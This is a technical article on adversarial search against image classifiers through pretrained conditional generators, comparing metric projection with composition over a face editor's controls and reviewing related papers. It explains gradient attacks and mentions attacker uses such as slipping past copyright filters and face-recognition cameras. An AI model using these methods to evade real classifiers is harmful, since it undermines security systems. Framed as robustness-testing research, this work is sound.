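# Constraining adversarial image search with a pretrained conditional generator

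## Adversarial examples, allowed changes and conditional image generators

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "horse" or "stop sign". An adversarial search starts from a picture that the classifier labels correctly and looks for a changed version that it mislabels. People run these searches to test a classifier before relying on it, or to learn how an attacker could exploit it. Most published searches are allowed to change every pixel separately by a small amount. Another approach is to search over the settings of a pretrained image editor, a network that can already put glasses on a face or change its apparent age. The hope is that every picture the search tries will look like a real photograph, because the editor was trained on real photographs. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues used this approach on face classifiers in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019).

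### The target model, its loss and its errors

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the CIFAR-10 dataset, is stored as 3,072 numbers (one per pixel in each of three colour channels), so it is a point $x$ in a 3,072-dimensional space. The classifier under attack, called the target model $f$, turns $x$ into one probability per class and predicts the most probable class. A loss function $L(f(x), y)$ compares those probabilities with the true label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to $y$. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01.

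Training computes how the loss varies with the network's weights and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss varies with the picture, which gives the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L(f(x), y)$. This gradient is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each number in the picture, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose. Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, produces the list with little computation.

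In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a wrong label of their choosing. They found a change that was hard to see for every picture they tried, and introduced the term "adversarial example" for the altered pictures. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On one small network for handwritten digits, adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors.

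*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple account of why small pixel changes can fool a network. If one unit of the network computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average magnitude $m$, then shifting every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$. The paper's attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies the same idea to a whole network in one step by adding $\epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$ to the image.

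The narrow definition of an adversarial example requires the changed image to lie within a fixed distance of the original. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer a broad definition that includes any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake. Searching through an image editor needs a definition between these two, because the edited image can differ visibly from the original, for example by adding glasses to a face, but should still show the same person.

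### The allowed set and the pixel ball

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, write the search as

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f(x'), y),$$

where the allowed set $S(x)$ holds the pictures that count as equivalent to $x$. Without it the problem is trivial: swap the horse for a photograph of a truck and the loss for "horse" shoots up. So nearly everything of interest depends on the choice of $S(x)$.

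The usual choice is an $\ell_p$ ball, $S(x) = \{x + \delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\}$, with

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For $p = 2$ this is ordinary Euclidean distance. As $p$ goes to infinity it becomes the largest change to any single number, and by convention $p = 0$ counts the changed pixels.

Projected gradient descent is the standard way to search such a ball. (The name comes from minimising; an attacker descends on the negative of the loss.) In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it for the $\ell_\infty$ ball, each round computes

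$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\big).$$

The inner part takes a step of size $\alpha$ that should raise the loss. The metric projection $\Pi$ then replaces the result with the nearest point in the ball.

The nearest point in the $\ell_\infty$ ball is easy to find because each pixel value can be clipped separately. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255 when they train on CIFAR-10. On a scale from 0 to 255, a pixel that started at 120 can therefore range from 112 to 128. Suppose the search started from a random point in the ball and has brought this pixel to 127. If the gradient is positive, the next step moves the pixel to 129, and clipping returns it to 128. A pixel that started at 250 can rise only to 255, the maximum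 in an 8-bit image, although the budget would allow 258.

The ball has an exact definition, and gradient methods search it well. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around a picture, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that the search wasn't missing much worse errors nearby. It doesn't show whether the ball contains the right pictures.

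### Why the ball is a poor account of realistic change

Adding dark-framed glasses to a pale face might lower a pixel on the cheek from 200 to 30, a change of 170 levels against a budget of 8. Dimming the room by 40 levels changes every pixel by five times the budget. Even changes that hardly anybody would notice can exceed it. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two CIFAR-10 pictures after slight shifts and rotations. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values had changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1.

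The ball also contains many pictures that no camera would take. A typical attack slightly changes thousands of pixels, each in the direction that raises one particular network's loss, and Goodfellow and colleagues describe such inputs as unlikely to occur naturally. The errors are real, but they are little evidence of how the target model will handle a photo of someone wearing new glasses.

A small distance from the original image does not guarantee that an altered image keeps its correct label. Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label unaltered images, images altered by ordinary attacks on a network, and images with changes of similar size designed to mislead both people and the network.

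| Distance used | Pictures | People's accuracy, unaltered | Ordinary attack | Built to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$, 4 to 5% of pixels on average | Handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| $\ell_2$, distance 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| $\ell_\infty$, distance 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last column is a worst case because a member of the team redrew the digits by hand in a photo editor, and the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1 is about three times the 8/255 now common. But the problem persists at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a standard suite of attacks on their most robust CIFAR-10 network and estimated, from a small human study, that roughly 10% of the attacked images no longer matched their original label.

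So the ball excludes many realistic changes and includes some that alter the label. A larger $\epsilon$ would include more realistic changes, but also far more that alter the label.

### The manifold assumption

The missing realistic pictures are usually described geometrically. In *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) state the simplest form of the assumption, that data such as natural images lie on an unknown surface, or manifold, of dimension $d^*$ inside the $D$-dimensional space of pixel values, where $d^* < D$. Roughly, $d^*$ is the number of independent ways a picture can vary while still looking natural.

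Two intuitions support this. Natural images are sparse, in that setting every pixel at random would practically never produce one. They also vary smoothly, since any natural image can be deformed slightly into another. Studies that estimate the intrinsic dimension of common image collections also put it orders of magnitude below the number of pixels.

Under this assumption, almost all points in a ball around $x$ are off the surface, because the ball has volume in pixel space and a lower-dimensional surface has none, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. The ball also leaves out images farther along the surface, such as the same face in glasses or in evening light.

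Requiring realistic images to lie exactly on the surface is too strict. A photograph with one pixel changed by one level may well be off the surface but would still look realistic. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues list looser versions, in which the data only concentrate near a surface, or in which the dimension differs from region to region. The looser reading seems more sensible for an adversarial search. Either way, nobody has an equation for the surface, and a search needs some way to stay close to it.

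### Networks that turn controls into pictures

One way to define the allowed changes is to use a generator, a trained network that turns a fairly short list of numbers into a picture. A conditional generator $G(x, a)$ also takes an existing image $x$ and returns a version edited according to the control values $a$.

An encoder-decoder attribute editor is the closest to an ordinary photo editor. The encoder compresses $x$ into an internal vector, the latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that code and attribute values such as "glasses: 0.8". The decoder could ignore these values if the code already contains the same information. One such editor, Fader Networks, therefore trains an auxiliary network to predict the attributes from the latent code, and trains the encoder to produce codes that make the prediction fail. Another, AttGAN, drops this constraint on the code as too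 restrictive, and instead trains the model so that edited pictures show the requested attributes and unedited ones match the original. As Joshi and colleagues note, the attributes are never perfectly separated, so changing one can change others.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random latent codes into pictures, and the discriminator tries to tell those pictures from real ones. After training, a user discards the discriminator and makes pictures by choosing latent codes. Some versions also accept a class label. GANs often produce sharper pictures than the autoencoders described next. However, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) write in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* that GAN training is less stable and can end in mode collapse, where the generator produces only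 a narrow selection of what the data contain.

A variational autoencoder also has an encoder and a decoder, but its encoder outputs a probability distribution over latent codes. During training, the decoder receives a code sampled from this distribution. One part of the training loss penalises differences between the original image and its copy, and the other keeps the distribution of codes close to a simple reference such as a standard normal. The random sampling makes nearby codes decode to similar images, which helps a search that moves in small steps.

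A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that adds noise to real pictures over many steps until almost nothing else is left. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. Stable Diffusion, a widely used example, does this on a compressed latent array, guided by a text prompt, and a decoder then expands the result into a full-sized picture. The controls are the starting noise, the prompt, and a guidance setting for how closely the picture should follow the prompt.

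Not all of these designs start from a given photograph. An attribute editor does, and an autoencoder can, because its encoder produces a code for any input. A plain GAN or a text-driven diffusion model starts from noise, so a search over its controls explores variations on an image the model generated. In their comparison, Maryam and colleagues therefore had to start from encoded test images for the autoencoders and from random vectors for the other two.

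"Pretrained" means that somebody has finished training the generator before the attack begins. Its weights then stay fixed, as do those of the target model, and only the search variable moves: the attribute values, the latent code or some other internal quantity. The allowed set becomes

$$S_G(x) = \{G(x, a) : a \in A\},$$

the range of the generator over the permitted control values $A$. (Wong and Kolter go a step further and train a generator for this very purpose.) If $G$ is smooth and has $k$ controls, its range has at most $k$ dimensions, so it is at least the right sort of object to stand in for a surface of realistic pictures. The bounds on $A$ matter as well. Maryam and colleagues clamp their latent vectors to the values seen in training, because vectors far outside can decode to unrealistic images.

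### What a valid edit has to satisfy

A valid edit must look realistic, remain a version of the input, and keep the input's true label. An image can meet two of these requirements and fail the third. A flawless photograph of a different woman is realistic and keeps the label "woman", but it is not a version of the original. A face with one eye smeared across the cheek may still be recognisably the same person with the same label, but it is not realistic. A handwritten 9 whose loop has opened until everybody reads it as a 4 is a realistic digit and a small change from the original, but it is no longer a 9. Maryam and colleagues therefore score realism and label separately.

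Real attackers do not always need to meet all three requirements, as scenarios from Gilmer and colleagues show. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter must preserve that particular match, but viewers will tolerate odd cropping. A banned visitor trying to get past both a face-recognition camera and a guard must look like a real person, but which person hardly matters. For testing a classifier, all three requirements are the natural standard, because the classifier's developers could dismiss an example that fails any one of them.

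Whether an edit preserves the correct label also depends on the task. Adding glasses to a face preserves the label if the target model recognises identities, but changes it if the model detects glasses, in which case the model's output should change too.

The search maximises $L(f(x'), y)$ with $y$ held at the original label. Turning the picture into a real member of another class reliably raises this loss, and nothing in the objective prevents it. The risk probably grows as classifiers improve and leave fewer true errors to find. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites supporting evidence from a human assessment by Riccio and Tonella, in which generated pictures that caused failures were more likely to be invalid when the system under test was good.

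## The two steps: raising the loss and returning to the allowed set

Joshi and colleagues describe adversarial searches in general using the two steps of projected gradient descent. The first step finds a direction in which the target model's loss rises, and the second projects the result onto the set of viable solutions. In their attack, the viable set is the range of a face editor, meaning all the images it can output. The first step needs no new method, but the second is much harder than clipping to a pixel ball because there is no known formula for the nearest image that a given neural network can output.

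An attacker can use metric projection, searching numerically for that nearest output after every pixel step. Alternatively, the attacker can use composition, changing the editor's controls instead of the pixels, so that every candidate is already an output of the editor and needs no projection. Joshi and colleagues write of "projection", but their algorithm uses composition. The two procedures generally pick different edits, even if they start from the same photo and the same gradient.

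### Projection onto a generator's range in image recovery

Shah and Hegde (2018), in *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using GAN Priors*, alternated gradient steps with metric projection onto a GAN's range. Their paper came a year before the face-editor attack, which Chinmay Hegde also co-wrote. They wanted to recover an image $x^*$ from measurements $y = Mx^*$, where each measurement is a randomly weighted sum of the pixel values. With fewer measurements than pixels, infinitely many pictures fit the data exactly, and nearly all of them look like noise. They therefore accepted only pictures that a trained generator $G(z)$ can produce from some latent code $z$.

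They start from a blank image, and each round computes

$$w_t = x_t + \eta M^\top (y - Mx_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = G\big(\arg\min_z \|w_t - G(z)\|\big).$$

The first formula is an ordinary gradient step on the pixels, with step size $\eta$, that brings the picture's measurements closer to $y$. The generator usually can't produce the resulting picture $w_t$, so the second formula finds the latent code whose output is nearest to $w_t$ and continues from that output. Because this minimisation has no closed-form solution, Shah and Hegde run another gradient descent over $z$ inside every round.

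Shah and Hegde tested the alternating method on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, using a latent code of 20 numbers and 15 rounds of 200 inner updates, or 3,000 updates in total. They allowed the same number of updates for an earlier method by Bora and colleagues, which works by composition because it fits the latent code directly to the measurements. The alternating method had lower error on ten test digits, and came close to zero error with 100 measurements of a 784-pixel image. The generator itself produced the test digits, so a perfect match existed for both methods to find. Shah and Hegde also allowed no restarts, although they say the method of Bora and colleagues needs several to perform well. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that projection can have lower error with a fixed number of updates and no restarts, but it gives little evidence about how the two methods compare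 at their best.

Shah and Hegde also prove that their method converges under certain conditions. The measurements must keep different images in the range apart, meaning that $\|M(x_1 - x_2)\|^2 \ge \gamma \|x_1 - x_2\|^2$ up to a small constant, and must not stretch any difference too much. Each round then multiplies the squared measurement error by at most $1/(\eta\gamma) - 1$, up to a small constant. With $\eta\gamma = 0.8$, this squared error falls to a quarter or less every round.

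The proof assumes that the inner loop finds the nearest image. Raj, Li and Bresler (2019), in *GAN-based Projector for Faster Recovery with Convergence Guarantees in Linear Inverse Problems*, object that the inner problem is non-convex and that nothing guarantees its solution. They also consider the conditions on $M$ too strict to hold with a moderate number of measurements.

This guarantee wouldn't apply to an attack. In the recovery problem, the loss is a squared error and the correct image lies in the generator's range by assumption. A classifier's loss has a more complicated shape, and an editor's range may contain no misclassified image.

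### Both procedures applied to an editor

Let $x_t = G(x, a_t)$ be the current candidate, and let $g = \nabla L(f(x_t), y)$ be the gradient of the target model's loss with respect to the candidate's pixels. Metric projection computes

$$w_t = x_t + \eta g, \qquad a_{t+1} = \arg\min_{a \in A} \|G(x, a) - w_t\|.$$

The minimisation is an inversion of the editor, since it looks for the control values whose output best matches a given picture. Composition instead computes

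$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \eta \nabla_a L\big(f(G(x, a_t)), y\big).$$

Joshi and colleagues implement this by connecting the editor's output to the classifier's input and backpropagating through both networks. The backward pass goes first through the classifier, which yields $g$, and then through the editor, which converts $g$ into one slope per control. This is presumably why they still count two steps. But the calculation doesn't find the picture nearest to $w_t$, so their "projection" guarantees only that the result lies in the range.

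Composition takes far less compute than metric projection. With composition, an attack of 100 rounds needs 100 forward and backward passes through the editor and the classifier. Metric projection with 100 inner updates per round, which Shah and Hegde used for faces, needs 100 passes through the classifier and 10,000 through the editor.

Raj and colleagues avoid the inner minimisation loop by training an extra network to estimate the latent code for any picture, including pictures outside the generator's range. Projection then takes one pass through this network and the generator. The paper's abstract gives a speed-up of 60 to 80 times over earlier GAN-based methods, while the main text gives 30 to 40 times on celebrity faces. Their convergence proof still holds if the projected image is somewhat worse than the nearest one, but the final squared error is then proportional to the shortfall.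 With a diffusion model, adding noise to a picture and removing it again can approximate the projection.

### The two updates near a single image

To see how the two procedures differ for small steps, let $J$ be the Jacobian of $G$ with respect to $a$ at the current controls. $J$ has one row for each pixel value and one column for each control, and each column is the rate at which the image changes with that control. A small change $\Delta a$ in the controls therefore changes the image by about $J \Delta a$.

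By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the controls is $J^\top g$. Composition changes the controls by $\eta J^\top g$, and so it moves the image by about

$$\eta\, J J^\top g.$$

For metric projection, replace the editor's output by its linear approximation, $G(x, a_t + \Delta a) \approx x_t + J \Delta a$. The inner problem becomes

$$\min_{\Delta a} \|J \Delta a - \eta g\|^2,$$

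which is ordinary least squares. Setting the derivative to zero gives $J^\top J \Delta a = \eta J^\top g$. If the columns of $J$ are linearly independent, the image moves by about

$$\eta\, J (J^\top J)^{-1} J^\top g.$$

This is the orthogonal projection of the pixel step $\eta g$ onto the tangent space of the range, which is the linear space of all image changes that the controls can produce to first order. The Gauss-Newton method solves nonlinear least-squares problems by repeatedly linearising them in this way, so the formula is one Gauss-Newton step for computing the metric projection, starting from the current controls.

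Composition is also a metric projection that stops after one inner gradient step, provided the inner loop minimises $\tfrac12 \|G(x, a) - w_t\|^2$ by plain gradient descent from the current controls $a_t$. At $a_t$, $G(x, a_t) - w_t = -\eta g$, so the first inner update moves the controls in the direction $J^\top g$, just as composition does. This link needs no linear approximation.

A toy editor with three pixels and two controls makes the difference concrete. Let

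$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

One unit of the first control changes the first pixel by 2, one unit of the second control changes the second pixel by 0.5, and neither control affects the third pixel. The first three rows of the table leave out the common factor $\eta$.

| | Composition | Tangent-space projection |
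|---|---|---|
| Change in the controls | (2, 0.5) | (0.5, 2) |
| Change in the image | (4, 0.25, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| First-order rise in the loss | 4.25 | 2 |
| Rise per unit of control change | 2.06 | 0.97 |
| Rise per unit of pixel change | 1.06 | 1.41 |

Projection removes the third component of the gradient and leaves the other two unchanged. Composition moves the first pixel 16 times as far as the second, although the gradient is the same for both. A control's strength counts twice because a stronger control gets a larger change, and each unit of that change has a larger effect on the image. More generally, composition scales each independent direction of image change by the square of the corresponding singular value of $J$, which is the factor by which $J$ stretches that direction.

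Both answers are valid. Composition gives the fastest rise in the loss per unit of control change, and projection gives the fastest rise per unit of pixel change. Pixel distance is a poor guide to realism, so there is no strong reason to insist on the nearest image in pixels. But composition depends on the sliders' arbitrary units. If the editor's designer rescaled the second slider so that one new unit equalled four old ones, its column would change from 0.5 to 2 and composition would give (4, 4, 0). The editor could still produce exactly the same pictures, and projection would still give (1, 1, 0).

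The tangent-space formula can move weak controls too far. If the second control changed its pixel by only 0.01 per unit, projection would move that control by $100\eta$, while composition would move it by $0.01\eta$. A change of $100\eta$ could easily exceed the permitted values, and the linear approximation would be useless long before that. The standard fix is to add a constant $\mu$ to the diagonal of $J^\top J$ before inverting it. As $\mu$ increases from near zero to very large values, the update changes from nearly the projection to a short step in the direction of composition.

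### What a search gains by leaving the range

Shah and Hegde argue that leaving the range between steps lessens the problem of local minima. For example, the range could be shaped like the letter U, with two upright arms one unit apart. The candidate is halfway up the left arm, and the gradient points straight across the gap. Moving up or down the arm doesn't raise the loss to first order, so $J^\top g = 0$ and composition stops. A pixel step of length 0.8 lands in the gap, 0.2 from the right arm. The nearest output is now on that arm, so metric projection moves the candidate there.

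This works only if the step is long enough and the inner loop finds the right arm. If the inner loop starts from the current controls, its gradient direction is also $J^\top g$, which is zero, so it never moves. According to Raj and colleagues, Shah and Hegde's inner loop starts from a random latent code, so it can land anywhere. Some of the advantage in the digit experiment may have come from this randomness, and composition could also have had it through restarts.

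A jump can also be unwelcome. In a plain GAN, the two arms could hold the faces of two different people. The risk is lower with an editor because every output starts from the same photo.

### Why an editor is not a projection

Raj and colleagues give two defining properties of a projection $P$ onto a set. It is idempotent, so $P(P(w)) = P(w)$, because it leaves points already in the set unchanged, and $P(w)$ is the point of the set nearest to $w$. An editor generally has neither property. It also doesn't take the right kind of input, since in composition it never receives the pixel-stepped picture $w_t$.

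Let $a_0$ be the attribute values that a photo $x$ already has. Ideally $G(x, a_0)$ would equal $x$. Joshi and colleagues require their editor to reconstruct whatever the attributes don't cover, but training achieves this only approximately, since the encoder compresses the photo and the decoder cannot restore every detail. The original photo is therefore usually outside the editor's range, and the search starts from a slightly different picture. In principle the target model could mislabel $G(x, a_0)$ before the search changes any attribute. Checking the classifier on this unedited reconstruction first would help avoid attributing an error to an edit, such as added glasses, when blur caused it.

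Editing an image twice can also give a different result from editing it once, whereas a second projection changes nothing. Suppose each pass through an editor keeps 90% of the contrast in fine skin texture. Two passes then keep only 81%, and a search that fed every candidate back into the editor would produce smoother and smoother faces. The algorithm of Joshi and colleagues avoids this cumulative loss because it edits the same input photo in every round and changes only the controls.

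A true projection onto an editor's range requires solving the inner minimisation over $a$, or approximating it well. Some defences apply the same kind of operation to input images to clean them before classification.

### Latent steps as steps along the data manifold

Composition does follow a gradient along the range if distance there has a different meaning. Winkler, Leaver Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Diffeomorphic Optimization*, prove this for generators that are smooth and invertible. With an ordinary flat latent space, their theorem reads

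$$G\big(z - \lambda \nabla_z L(G(z))\big) = \exp_{G(z)}\big(-\lambda\, \mathrm{grad}\, L + O(\lambda^2)\big),$$

where $L$ is any differentiable loss on the generator's output and $\lambda$ is the step size. On the left is a gradient step on the latent code, followed by the generator. On the right is a gradient step along the surface of generated data: $\mathrm{grad}\, L$ is the direction along the surface in which the loss rises fastest, and $\exp$ means following the straightest path on the surface in the given direction. The two agree up to a correction of order $\lambda^2$. An attack has a plus sign in place of the minus.

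The proof has two parts. First, a smooth map carries a short straight step in latent space to a nearly straight step on the surface, in the direction that $J$ gives. Second, $J$ times the latent gradient is the surface gradient, provided that one measures lengths on the surface in latent units. In the three-pixel example, a change of 2 in the first pixel and a change of 0.5 in the second both count as one unit, because each takes one unit of control. Under this distance, the steepest direction is (4, 0.25, 0). The theorem shows that composition is the natural step under this distance, which the generator defines, but not that composition is equivalent to metric projection in pixels.

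The theorem also assumes that the generator's outputs form the data manifold. A badly trained generator that is smooth and invertible would satisfy the same equation, but the search would then follow a surface of poor images.

The flow and diffusion models that Winkler and colleagues use have as many latent numbers as data values, so $J$ is square. If $J$ is also invertible, $J(J^\top J)^{-1} J^\top$ is the identity matrix, and the tangent-space projection leaves every gradient unchanged because the range has the full dimension of the data space. Only the uneven scaling in $J J^\top$ can then keep such a search near the data.

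Winkler and colleagues expect the singular values of $J$ to be small in directions that point away from the data. If the toy editor had a third control that changed the third pixel by 0.01 per unit, composition would move that pixel by $0.0001\eta$, while projection would move it by the full $\eta$. Composition is therefore the safer procedure for these models. This also means that trajectories stay on the manifold only to a degree, although the paper describes them as "on-manifold by construction".

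Apart from a toy problem with rotations, the experiments concern proteins and other molecules rather than pictures. In one, the goal was to push parts of a protein's backbone into a different range of angles. Latent steps brought 91.3% of the residues into the target range, compared with 63.3% for guidance, a common alternative that adds a correction at each stage of generation, even with careful tuning. The main drawback is the compute needed to backpropagate through the whole generation process. According to the paper, this is acceptable for proteins because laboratory tests are the bottleneck. It might be less acceptable for an attack on thousands of images.

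### Latent steps that leave the trained region

Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, warn that plain gradient steps on the latent code can move it away from the codes seen in training, so that the decoder has to extrapolate. They study counterfactual explanations, which are realistic changes to an input that would switch a classifier's decision, such as what would have to differ for a person to be classified as a high earner. The calculation is nearly the same as for an adversarial attack, except that the new label should be correct for the changed input.

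They illustrate the danger with points on a wavy sheet in three dimensions that has a hole in the middle. Plain latent steps in a variational autoencoder strayed from the data. They also trained a normalizing flow, an invertible generator covered by Winkler and colleagues' theorem, and its paths ran through the hole. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a continuous invertible map cannot turn a latent space without holes into a range with one. The flow's range therefore includes the hole, and a path across it counts as a path along the surface.

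The remedy that Pegios and colleagues propose is to measure latent steps by their effect on the output. Their decoder produces a mean output $\mu(z)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(z)$, with Jacobians $J_\mu$ and $J_\sigma$. They define

$$H(z) = J_\mu^\top J_\mu + J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma$$

and replace the latent gradient $\nabla_z L$ with $H^{-1} \nabla_z L$, rescaled to a fixed length. The matrix $H$ is called a pull-back metric because it carries distances in the output back to the latent space. With the first term alone, the update points in the direction of the tangent-space projection derived above. It therefore no longer depends on how the latent space is labelled, but it doesn't discourage the search from leaving the trained region.

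The second term does this through $\sigma$, which Pegios and colleagues construct to be small near the latent codes of the training data and large elsewhere. Suppose that in the toy example one unit of the second control also raised the uncertainty by 3. The second diagonal entry of $H$ would rise from 0.25 to 9.25, and the image would move by (1, 0.027, 0) before rescaling, instead of (1, 1, 0). The search would almost stop using that control. A path can still cross a region without data, but the second term penalizes this heavily, and the protection depends on how accurately $\sigma$ is estimated.

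They tested this on census records with 13 features, using a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. After 150 unconstrained steps, plain latent descent was on average 0.41 from the nearest training record, and descent with the metric was 0.05 away. Plain descent changed the classifier's decision in 99% of cases, and descent with the metric did so in 97%. After 50 steps the figures were 99% and 70%, so descent with the metric was somewhat slower.

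Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, ran a similar comparison on images, with StyleGAN2 generators and binary classifiers. They argue against pulling back either pixel distance or distance in an ordinary classifier's features, since adversarial examples exploit those features. Their metric uses several layers of a network that resists adversarial examples.

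They also optimise a path of latent codes instead of a single point. The path starts at the input and ends at a real image of the target class, such as a dog if the input is a cat. The first phase keeps both ends fixed and makes the path as short as possible under the robust metric. The second phase frees the far end and pulls it back towards the input while the classifier still returns the target label.

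The table gives the results on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of a network's features for generated and real images, and lower is better. Robust FID is the same measure, but uses a network that resists adversarial examples. A positive semantic margin means the picture lies among real images of the target class.

| Latent search | FID | Robust FID | Semantic margin | Classifier's label changed |
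|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 23.5 | 46.7 | −0.14 | 92% |
| Plain steps with a pixel-distance penalty | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 | 98% |
| Pixel metric | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.03 | 96% |
| Classifier-feature metric | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 | 94% |
| Path under the robust metric | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 | 95% |

All five methods nearly always changed the classifier's label, so they differ mainly in the pictures they produced. Correcting for the generator's geometry with the pixel metric almost halved FID compared with plain steps. Some of that gain may not reflect realism, because the real images in the comparison seem to come from the target class, and a realistic image that still showed its original class would then score badly. The pixel-distance penalty kept its pictures closest to the originals in Euclidean pixel distance, at 0.73 against 1.14 for the robust path. In robust features, the robust path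 was closer, at 0.31 against 2.70 for the penalty. Zaher and colleagues measured the robust-feature distances with a different robust network from the one that guided their search, but a measure of this kind probably still favours their method.

Zaher and colleagues' standard of success is wrong for an attack. An explanation should turn the cat into a dog, and a high semantic margin means that it did. In an adversarial search, that edit is invalid because it changes the image's true label. Zaher and colleagues fault the pixel metric for often producing on-manifold adversarial examples, which are realistic images that still show the original class, but someone testing a classifier is looking for those images. The pixel metric with an uncertainty term therefore looks more useful for an attack, and the robust path would probably steer the search away from the errors it was meant to find.

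### An explicit projection onto a learned surface

Mahler, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent*, carry out both original steps literally, without a neural generator. They estimate the surface for one class from its training pictures, using a weighted graph that links similar pictures. From the graph they compute the tangent plane at any picture, and a map that takes a picture that lies off the surface to approximately the nearest point on it.

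Each round computes the gradient of the target model's loss and projects it onto the surface's tangent plane. It takes a step in that direction, then applies the map that returns the point from the plane to the curved surface. The loop ends when the target model misclassifies the image. The search has no separate limit on pixel changes, so the image can change as much as the surface allows.

The pictures are computer renderings of seven types of vehicle, with viewpoints one degree apart around the vehicle and from 1 to 45 degrees above it. In the first example, the classifier had trained on views from 10 to 30 degrees above. The search started from a pickup truck at 30 degrees and reached a misclassified view at 39.36 degrees. Rendered pictures from that region confirmed that the classifier fails there. This is hardly surprising, because the training set had no views from that angle.

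The second example stayed within the training angles and used a network trained to resist adversarial examples. The search produced pictures of a luxury SUV that the network misclassified as a box truck. Many showed a reflection on the side of the vehicle, and the team found that training pictures with such reflections often caused the same mistake.

Projection onto the tangent plane shrank the gradient by several orders of magnitude. The gradients had lengths around 0.001, and Mahler and colleagues had to multiply them by about 2.4 million in the first example to move the picture far enough. So in these cases almost all of the gradient pointed off the surface. If the same holds for photographs, a search that stays in a generator's range can't use most of the gradient that an ordinary pixel attack exploits.

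These are two worked examples without success rates, and the method relied on pictures that densely cover every viewpoint. Mahler and colleagues acknowledge that real photographs of a class typically vary less continuously, and that the method needs more work to handle them.

They also suggest placing their projection in front of a network and differentiating through both, which would be composition with a projector instead of an editor. For an exact nearest-point projection, the derivative at a picture already on the surface is the orthogonal projection onto the tangent plane, so composition would move the toy image by (1, 1, 0), the same as metric projection to first order. With an editor, the step is (4, 0.25, 0) because the search variable is a set of sliders, each with its own strength.

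## Searching the attribute controls of a pretrained face editor

Joshi and colleagues wanted to know how often a face classifier fails if an attacker can change only a few visible attributes, such as glasses, age or the shape of the nose. They assumed the attacker has full access to the classifier, including its gradients. Their main target model labels celebrity photos as male or female. Every candidate image came from one of two published face editors, Fader Networks or AttGAN.

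An editor $G(x, a)$ should reproduce everything in the photo that the attributes don't cover, such as the person's identity, and change each attribute independently, with as little effect as possible on the rest of the picture. The range of an editor with both properties would reasonably approximate the set of natural changes to those attributes. Real editors have these properties only in part, which affects how to interpret the results.

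### How the two editors learn to change a face

Large collections of photos showing the same people with and without glasses are rare, so both editors are trained on unpaired photos. These come from CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 celebrity photos with yes-or-no labels for attributes such as "eyeglasses".

The encoder that Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017), in *Fader Networks*, describe compresses a photo of 256 by 256 pixels into a latent code of 2,048 numbers, or one for every 96 pixel values. To keep the attributes out of this code, the encoder and decoder train against the auxiliary network introduced earlier, which tries to predict them. They minimise

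$$\|D(E(x), a_0) - x\|^2 - \lambda \log P(1 - a_0 \mid E(x)).$$

Here $E$ is the encoder, $D$ is the decoder, $a_0$ holds the photo's true attributes, and $P$ is the probability that the auxiliary network assigns to the opposite attributes. The first term penalises poor reconstruction of the photo. The second is low when the auxiliary network predicts the wrong attributes. Once the code contains no information about the glasses, the decoder can restore them only from the attribute value it receives.

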